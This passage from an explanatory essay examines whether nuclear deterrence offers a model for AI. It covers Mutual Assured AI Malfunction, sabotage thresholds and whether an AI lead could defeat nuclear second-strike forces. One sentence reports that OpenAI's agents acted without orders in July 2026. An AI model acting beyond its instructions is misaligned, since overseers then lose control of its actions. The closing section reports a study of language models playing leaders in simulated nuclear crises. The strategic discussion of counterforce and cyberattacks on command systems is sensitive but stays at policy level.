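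| Attribution | A missile's path points to its origin | Software can imitate another country's methods |
| Credible threat | Strong when survival is at stake | Doubtful, since an attack on a data centre could itself bring retaliation |

States also use AI every day. A government can leave its warheads in storage without affecting ordinary life, so a rule against using them is easy to follow. But it would lose a great deal if its companies, hospitals and ministries stopped using AI, so a rival can't treat all use as a breach and has to find some narrower activity to forbid.

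AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Each additional warhead requires a factory and either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but anyone who steals a model's files can run it on any suitable chips. This makes a monopoly hard to keep, which could preserve parity, but it also makes a limit hard to enforce, since destroying one copy leaves the others.

A rival might also reach an important threshold unnoticed. According to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 after British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw further evidence. Aircraft could not collect comparable evidence of a new AI model, and even its developers may need time to find out what it can do.

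The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could accept the measurement because it depended on physics. Researchers who look inside neural networks for dangerous abilities can't yet provide evidence that their whole field would accept.

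A threat against a government works only if that government can stop its AI companies. AI can also act without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Unlike a warhead, which can't choose a target, a very capable model might endanger the state that built it as well as that state's rivals.

Slow adoption could make AI less alarming than the atomic bomb, whose effect on Hiroshima was immediate and visible to everyone. The Modern War Institute article suggests that even a very powerful model might change the balance of power slowly. If so, a rival would have more time to respond without attacking.

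### What scholars get from the analogy

Proposals modelled on nuclear policy are common. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, but Hatz replies that the analogy has three uses that don't depend on a close resemblance.

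One use of the analogy is to supply concepts. Hatz cites work by Stafford and colleagues, who combined the security dilemma of an arms race with the uncertainty of a race for patents. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner. They drew part of the model, though not this result, from nuclear history.

The analogy can also serve as a warning, since nuclear history suggests that China would reject an AI agreement that fixed an American lead in place, as Salib also argues. In 1946 the Baruch Plan would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

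Nuclear history is also a precedent for radical proposals. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed giving up national control of a decisive weapon, and some scholars have revived that idea for AI. This is the weakest of the three uses of the analogy. The precedent is a reason to discuss such plans, but the original ones failed.

The concepts and warnings from nuclear deterrence apply well to AI because they allow for differences between the two technologies. Copying a nuclear institution or threat is much riskier, because the original may depend on a condition that AI doesn't meet. Anyone proposing this has to show that sabotage, inspection or retaliation would work against AI, not just that it worked against missiles.

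### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed attempt to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

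The rivals could respond in stages:

1. They spy on the project to learn what it is building.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for example by interfering with the training of a model.
3. They attack its data centres or power supply openly through computer networks.
4. They strike the data centres physically.
5. They attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This is called an escalation ladder, a term from Cold War strategy. Starting on a low rung gives the project's government a chance to stop before the dispute becomes a war. It also lets the attackers find out whether mild measures are enough.

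Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways for states to make MAIM safer. States would discuss which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them heavily. Inspections and checks on where chips are would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the restraint on fortification with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so remained vulnerable to each other.

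Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The evidence for this is thin. Data centres are vulnerable and states spy on one another's companies, but deterrence also requires governments to believe that crossing some line will bring an attack. MIRI pointed out in April 2025 that, apart from export controls, nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. MAIM's proponents were more cautious in a TIME opinion article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expect it to become the default regime.

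Even that prediction may be too strong. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides it into three steps, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China delays American development by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

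The product of these probabilities is about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and he says so. Multiplying them is still useful because it shows that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still think the whole sequence is unlikely.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

Suppose that a state would gain *G* from a successful bid for dominance and lose *L* if its rivals sabotaged it, and that holding back is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the bid is worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL* on average. It is not worth making when:

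*s* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time. The threshold is high because dominance is worth far more than the data centres the loser would have to rebuild. Other assumptions change the threshold considerably.

| Assumption | Gain | Loss | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| The prize is ten times larger | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
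| Rivals also punish the state in other ways | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Rivals stay close, so winning brings less | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| An unsabotaged bid has a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing 500 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Existing evidence gives little reason to expect sabotage to have a 91 per cent chance of stopping an AI project. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. This figure is a share of machines rather than a probability of stopping a project, but a developer that lost 11 per cent of its chips could carry on. MIRI also reports that players in tabletop exercises often had the United States and China sabotage each other. In the exercises the MIRI author had seen, sabotage slowed development but never halted it.

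A state that can rebuild may also try again. If sabotage succeeded 80 per cent of the time, it would stop an average of four attempts before one got through. A patient state would lose 40 on the four failures and gain 100 from the eventual success, for a net gain of 60. Sabotage would still have to succeed 91 per cent of the time to deter the state, but any lower rate would only delay the state's success.

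Sabotage could raise the threatened loss, and so lower the threshold, by reaching beyond the project, as assumed in the third row of the table. A threat to make an AI project fail is deterrence by denial, which MIRI describes as usually more stable than deterrence by punishment. Threatening a rival's ports or power stations because of its AI research would bring MAIM closer to the nuclear model, but it would also raise the risk of war.

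Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that halted its AI development would lose essentially as much as one whose rivals had sabotaged it, because either way it would lose the programme. If so, sabotage adds no loss beyond that of holding back, so *L* falls to 0 and sabotage could deter a bid only if it were certain.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered this and other objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They tie the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous methods. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A state that avoided this could keep its other models and data centres, so it would lose less by holding back than by being sabotaged. This answers the RAND objection as long as the forbidden activity stays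 narrow.

They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if a determined state makes a bid anyway, because that state would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions to everyone else. This reply succeeds, but it changes the claim, since MAIM could then be useful without deterring anyone. A follower six months behind, for example, might erase the leader's advantage by delaying the leader for six months. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of MAIM's authors argued that the danger to a state comes from the gap in capability rather than from how advanced its rival is. By that reasoning, stealing a rival's model is also a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

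### Seeing a bid in time

Rivals can sabotage only the projects they know about. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China could watch each other closely enough. He gives four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 although its developers had used far less computing power than American companies.
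- A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can recognise it and governments can respond.
- Many laboratories would need watching, some of them spread over several sites.
- Spying to see how far a rival has got looks much like spying to steal its work, so the watching itself could increase tension.

Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a government may make: attacking a harmless project, or missing a dangerous one until it is too late. He also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and therefore wants to attack first.

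Suppose that 5 per cent of the projects worrying a government are real bids for dominance. Suppose also that its analysts identify 90 per cent of the real bids but raise false alarms over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If the government attacked every project they flagged, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless ones.

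Deterrence is also harder because rivals may fail to detect some bids. If they detect 95 per cent of bids and stop 95 per cent of those they detect, they stop about 90 per cent overall, just below the 91 per cent needed in the starting case. Both 95 per cent rates are much higher than anyone has reason to expect.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments accept MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, frightened governments would make the same mistakes and communicate less. They add that current data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that inspections would give governments better information.

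Hendrycks and colleagues are right about where the danger comes from, but they haven't shown that MAIM reduces it, since a doctrine of attacking on suspicion makes each false alarm more dangerous. Inspections could show what a data centre is being used for, which satellites can't, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack projects that it can't identify without inspections.

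The circle could be broken. Two governments might agree to inspections because both fear losing control of AI, or because each wants to know what the other is doing. The threat would then not be the main reason for the inspections.

### Where to draw the line

A leader could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, call this salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at fully autonomous AI research, which has the same problem because AI may take over research one task at a time. AI already speeds up the development of its successors, but people still direct the work, and a rival would have difficulty telling when they no longer made any important decisions.

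They reply that a line need not be exact. Laws forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining every case, and people still change their behaviour. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but the uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful. Governments can also clarify the line over time, and can use a minor act of sabotage to show that they consider it crossed.

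This reply largely succeeds. Deterrence doesn't need a precise line, although vague threats leave more room for accidents. The reply is weaker on timing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for warnings. Their critics think it might take days or weeks, in which case an escalation ladder that begins with mild sabotage would be too slow.

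MIRI would draw the line earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This limit would be easier to enforce because outsiders could observe violations more easily and would have more time to respond. But states would be less willing to accept it, because they would also give up many useful products and much scientific research. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states could choose earlier lines with wider safety margins, but they don't say how much ordinary AI those lines should forbid.

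### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the target could deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed this, they might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. The RAND researchers also warn that governments acting on poor intelligence could attack too early and start an escalation.

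Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the bid for dominance, and that threatening to stop such a bid is self-defence. They also expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both points concern whether sabotage would be justified, but an American president might find China's reasons understandable and still retaliate for a missile strike on Texas.

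One of their own examples adds to the difficulty. To show that vague threats can deter, they cite statements by American generals that a very destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But if that threat protects the grid, a similar one might protect the data centres, so their argument for vague threats is also a reason to think that the United States could deter sabotage of its own projects.

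History partly supports the sceptics. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered action against China's nuclear facilities, but the United States did not attack them, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that neither programme would have removed America's ability to retaliate, whereas superintelligence might. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

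They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That case shows that a powerful state will sometimes sabotage or bomb a project it fears, but it is a poor example of deterrence because the attacks became necessary only when threats had failed. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China, Russia and the United States have them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a developer that fears sabotage will be cautious whether or not it can identify the saboteur. This is true of deterrence by denial, but it conflicts with their idea that sabotage can send a message. If a training run fails after an anonymous attack, its developers may suspect a programming error or blame the wrong country. A state that wants its first act of sabotage to warn the target against crossing a line must let the target know who did it, which risks retaliation.

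The lower rungs are therefore the most believable part of MAIM. States already spy on and hack each other, so a covert attack on a training run would not be a great departure, though it would probably cause only delay. Missile strikes could do much more damage, but they are much harder to threaten credibly against a nuclear power.

### Would mutual restraint last?

Another objection comes from game theory. Under MAD, a state that launches first brings about its own destruction, so neither side can gain by abandoning restraint. A state that makes a bid under MAIM, however, might escape sabotage and win an enormous prize. If the prize is large enough, the two sides are back in the prisoner's dilemma. As *G* grows, the required success rate for sabotage approaches 100 per cent.

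Hendrycks and Khoja reject MAD as the standard for judging MAIM. They accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and say they base their case on the features of AI itself. They also ask less of MAIM than people ask of MAD, since it would have to prevent a destabilising bid only for some years, until states could build a system with better verification.

Mutual restraint is more likely to hold over the shorter period. If it had a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten. Whether these odds are good enough depends on what states do with the time and on what would happen without MAIM. A temporary arrangement may still be worth having, even with no guarantee that it would last as long as MAD.

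The assumption that the prize is unlimited is also doubtful. A state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would leave everyone worse off. In the table's last row, a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 500 lowers the threshold from 91 to 80 per cent. If leaders put that chance above about 17 per cent, the bid would not be worth making even if nobody tried to sabotage it. Evidence about loss of control could therefore deter a cautious government more effectively than sabotage. It would not deter a government that trusted its own engineers or expected a rival to take the same risk first.

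### Resilience instead of sabotage

Two of MAIM's critics at RAND have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, which they hope will deter conflict over AI without disrupting American technological progress. They also draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War.

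The two sides draw on different parts of that history. The 1972 treaty limited the defence of cities so that each superpower could still punish the other. Submarines and strengthened silos protected the weapons so that neither superpower could gain by striking first. If a data centre is like a city, fortifying it lets its owner make a bid for dominance without fear of punishment, whereas if it is like a missile silo, fortification removes a temptation to attack.

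A large data centre could run a country's hospitals and air defences while also training the model that its rivals fear. Those rivals could not cripple the training without endangering those services. States could reduce this problem by putting the most advanced training in separate, remote and inspectable sites while protecting the computers that daily life depends on. That would give MAIM's supporters a target and RAND's researchers some of the resilience they want. Companies would also have to give up the convenience of using the same chips for both jobs.

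## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A state that can retaliate after any nuclear attack has much less to fear from a rival's AI, even if its own data centres are vulnerable. The rival may grow richer and win more conventional wars, but it can't threaten that state's survival without putting its own cities at risk. If an AI lead took away the ability to retaliate, the leading state might be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

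Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably hold. They made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and Rodriguez (2026) interviewed them about it for the podcast 80,000 Hours in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage lets the United States impose its will on Russia or North Korea over the matters they care about most.

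*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks the winner of a race to AGI will rule the world. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, other nuclear states can still destroy the winner, so it won't rule. If AGI breaks deterrence, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins, because threatened states will take desperate risks to keep their arsenals usable.

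An AI lead could still matter a great deal even if nuclear deterrence holds. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because too little was at stake for Americans to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib accept that a state far ahead in AI could win proxy wars. They think a United States that lost the AI race could defend its own territory but probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. An AI lead could therefore determine what happens to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a committed nuclear protector, even while the nuclear powers stayed safe from one another.

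A state with an AI lead could try to escape nuclear retaliation in three ways. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fires them, disrupt the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It could also combine these, so that its missile defences would only have to stop weapons that survived a first strike.

### Cheap engineering and missile defence

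Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large AI lead could make such a strike realistic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker would have to do:

- prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires before the first warheads land;
- find and destroy the submarines;
- find and destroy the missiles carried on trucks;
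- destroy all the silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

He thinks the cost of doing all this, not the laws of physics, has protected deterrence so far. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work in aerospace, and that a state with a large lead could afford several enormous projects at once. He also thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. A lower death toll might make a leader more willing to order a strike, but it would not reduce the retaliation if the strike failed.

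Pimpale's argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio (*r* in Jervis's account of arms races), which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so *r* is 10 and the defender loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, *r* falls to 0.1 and the defender wins.

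An AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent through missile defence only if three doubtful assumptions held: intellectual work makes up nearly all of an interceptor's cost, the rival's missiles get no cheaper, and each interceptor stops one missile.

In the example, interceptors must become 100 times cheaper, but the article forecasts that military costs will fall only about tenfold. That would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, at which neither side has the advantage. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is intellectual work. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work took 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. To reach one-hundredth, the cost of materials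 and production would also have to fall by at least 97 per cent.

Pimpale expects bigger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and staff with security clearances. He gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is design and testing, which is expensive per unit because makers sell so few. But mass production also reduces the cost per unit, even without AI. A $1 billion design programme adds $10 million to the price of each interceptor if a state builds 100, but only $10,000 if it builds 100,000. China, with its large factories, could make that saving without leading in AI.

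Interceptors also miss. Pimpale notes in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that the United States has only 44 interceptors to defend against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If misses are independent, four shots at one missile give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, so the whole stock could cover 11 missiles. The table applies the same hit rate to Pimpale's prices and adds two hypothetical difficulties.

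| Assumption | Interceptors needed per missile | Price of each interceptor | Cost of countering one $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting figures | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Interceptors become 10 times cheaper | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 times cheaper, four shots at each missile | 4 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
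| The same, and each missile's warhead travels with nine convincing decoys | 40 | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Four shots and no decoys, but only one interceptor in 50 is within reach | 200 | $100,000 | $20 million |

The last row applies to interceptors in orbit. They might hit a missile before it releases its decoys, but because they circle the Earth, most would be out of reach at any moment. Pimpale suggests a constellation of about 100,000. At his lower price, they would cost $10 billion, and if one in 50 were within reach, there would be four for each of 500 missiles. That might be plenty after a successful first strike. But the rival could add missiles at the same site for a twentieth of what the leader would have to spend to counter them.

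AI could improve missile defence by predicting trajectories and telling warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy replies that such software would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, which the rival could corrupt by staging misleading missile tests. He also cites American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

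### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Pimpale imagines satellites with radar that detects the faint wakes of submarines, and others with lasers that can reach up to 200 metres down in clear weather. He accepts that these would reveal a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it. AI could steer the drones and combine their data with data from satellites and sonar.

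Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, however good the software. The search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it. Growing ship traffic is also making the ocean noisier while submarines become quieter. Nuclear submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew heard the other. Horowitz adds that small underwater drones have little power and poor communications, so trackers would need better batteries and electronics as well as better AI.

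The other side would also respond, perhaps by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming sensors, or keeping its submarines near home, where its own forces can protect them. This is an example of the RAND team's point that AI helps forces hide as well as find targets. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

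Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Physics therefore doesn't make every navy's submarines safe, and a country with a few noisy boats and one route to the open sea has more reason to worry than the United States.

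AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks. American agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and software trained on pictures of the launchers could greatly narrow the search. Horowitz objects that locating a truck doesn't destroy it. The position has to reach a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the truck moves. On open ground, doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in when the weapon arrives. Its owners can also use decoys or hang netting over roads, and none of this requires advanced AI.

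These defences work only when the launchers are away from their bases. In peacetime Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons at known locations, and most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. A state could reduce the danger by dispersing its launchers and sending more submarines on patrol, but this would increase wear, expense and accidents.

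### Interfering with command and control

A country with an AI lead that couldn't find all of a rival's nuclear weapons might try to stop the order to use them. The American system for warning, command and communication contains more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to help through cyberattacks that disable early warning or interrupt orders. Pimpale thinks systems like Anthropic's Mythos could confuse or delay a response.

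Delaying the victim's response could help an attacker against silos. By Pimpale's estimate, missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could land in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Delay would help much less against the victim's submarines at sea, because they can retaliate days later.

A cyberattack would also be hard to rehearse. Testing it on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear war, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it. Intruders would have to stay hidden until their access was needed, in what is probably one of the rival's best-protected systems, and the rival could use AI to look for them. Goldstein and Salib note that the warheads themselves aren't on any network.

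An attacker that broke every link to a country's capital might still face retaliation, because some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not answer. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

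### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Even very good odds against each submarine can leave a poor chance of destroying them all. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one survives. If the chance against each is 99 per cent, the risk that at least one survives is still about 10 per cent. The attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine to reduce that risk to about 1 per cent.

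The results change if the attacks are not independent. All ten might rely on the same sensors and software, so a decoy that worked against one could work against all of them.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | How the results are related | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors when any survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 65% | 1.5 |
| 95% | Independent | 40% | 1.2 |
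| 99% | Independent | 10% | 1.0 |
| 95% | All succeed or all fail | 5% | 10 |

If failures are correlated, the attacker is more likely to destroy every submarine, but a failed attack leaves the whole force intact. An attacker willing to gamble might prefer a 5 per cent chance of failure to a 40 per cent chance. Missile defence would be less useful after a failed attack, however, because it would have to stop the missiles from ten submarines instead of one or two. The attacker also couldn't be sure of the 95 per cent success rate, since no one can test the system against every submarine at once while the rival uses its wartime countermeasures.

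If the rival had 100 mobile launchers as well as its submarines, and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy them all only 33 per cent of the time. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let 20 through. To have an even chance of stopping all 200, it would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each one.

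Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, would not require a perfect disarming strike, because they see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They argue that even a partial ability to disarm a rival makes threats against it more credible, much as Kroenig argues about larger arsenals. Most academic specialists reply that the result would still be devastating if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through. AI could improve the odds enough to matter to supporters of damage limitation long before it met the specialists' standard. Whether a government would then use its advantage depends on what losses its leaders would accept.

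Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on its results, the president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on a system that had never faced a real test. But a leader who believed that the other side was about to strike might accept much worse odds.

### Whether the lead would last long enough

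Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rivals. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China reached the same level of AI engineering seven months later, it would have 17 months to use it before the United States finished even a two-year project. China could build cheaper missiles and decoys in that time, so its costs would not stay fixed, contrary to the assumption in the cost-exchange example.

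Pimpale accepts that a small lead makes success harder, but he expects that secrecy and AI's help with AI research could widen the lead. He also argues that the leader would answer each countermeasure faster than the follower could devise another. This is plausible for contests between software systems, but the argument is weaker when the countermeasure is physical, such as netting, a tunnel or a faster truck.

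Russia's position is worse. It has a very large nuclear arsenal but no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its forces to depend on open models several years behind the frontier. The gap with Russia could therefore last longer than an American project would take, even if the gap with China did not. But an attacker would also have to consider other nuclear powers. NATO's treaty, for example, would commit Britain and France to respond to an attack on the United States, though Pimpale thinks they might not.

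Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI produces a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, those states are vulnerable until they catch up. They would notice a vast new constellation of interceptors, but they might not notice that an intelligence agency had suddenly become much better at interpreting data it already collected. Such a breakthrough could expose mobile launchers before their owners knew they needed to change anything. The leading state would still have to plan and carry out the attack, and Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and political approval to take longer than the technical advance.

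Pimpale describes an earlier period when the United States may have been able to destroy the Soviet nuclear arsenal in a first strike, but did not try. In 1983 a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Pimpale says the US Navy could also track nearly all Soviet missile submarines at the time. Winter-Levy thinks the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

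### What states do when they doubt their deterrent

An AI lead could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a first strike feasible. Pimpale expects states that fear for their arsenals to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also attack the AI industry behind the threat, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). These reactions could come years before anyone finished the satellites and interceptors.

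Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures. A government that feared the assassination of its leaders by drones might let more people order a launch. It might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch, or threaten to explode a hidden stockpile at home, which would damage the global climate. Each measure would make retaliation harder to prevent but accidental or unauthorised use more likely. If a change in posture raised the yearly chance of an accidental launch from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance over 20 years would rise from 2 to 18 per cent.

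Horowitz applies this reasoning to the use of AI within nuclear forces. He predicts that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more willing it will be to use AI in dangerous ways, for instance to speed up warning and response. A state that trusts its submarines can wait and check, but one that expects to lose its arsenal within minutes may prefer a fast, unreliable system to a slow human one.

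He illustrates the danger with a false alarm from 1983. A Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and reported a malfunction. A future officer might be less inclined to doubt a warning from an AI system with a good record. Developers would also have to train such a system largely on simulated attacks, because there are so few real ones.

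This prediction is theoretical, and Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits the prediction, since Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's and it may therefore rely more on nuclear arms. But he also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which could explain Russia's choices equally well. North Korea and Pakistan would be better tests if outsiders could learn how they use AI.

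If Horowitz is right, belief in a capability gap can do harm before any gap exists. A government that wrongly thought a rival's AI could find its submarines might automate its warning system, which would increase the rival's risk of accidental war. The states most likely to take such steps would be the least willing to sign an agreement against them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop", and no way to hold one another to it.

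### Superiority and resolve in simulated crises

Winter-Levy says a "balance of nerves" decides disputes between nuclear powers more than the balance of power does. Payne (2026) found something similar in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear states in 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

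In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear strength but lost all four games against the other models. It usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Payne concludes that superior capability brings no strategic benefit without the willingness to use it.

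The game's rules partly produced this result. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain ended the game. A restrained player would therefore lose territory to an aggressive one, whatever weapons it held. The sample was also small, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

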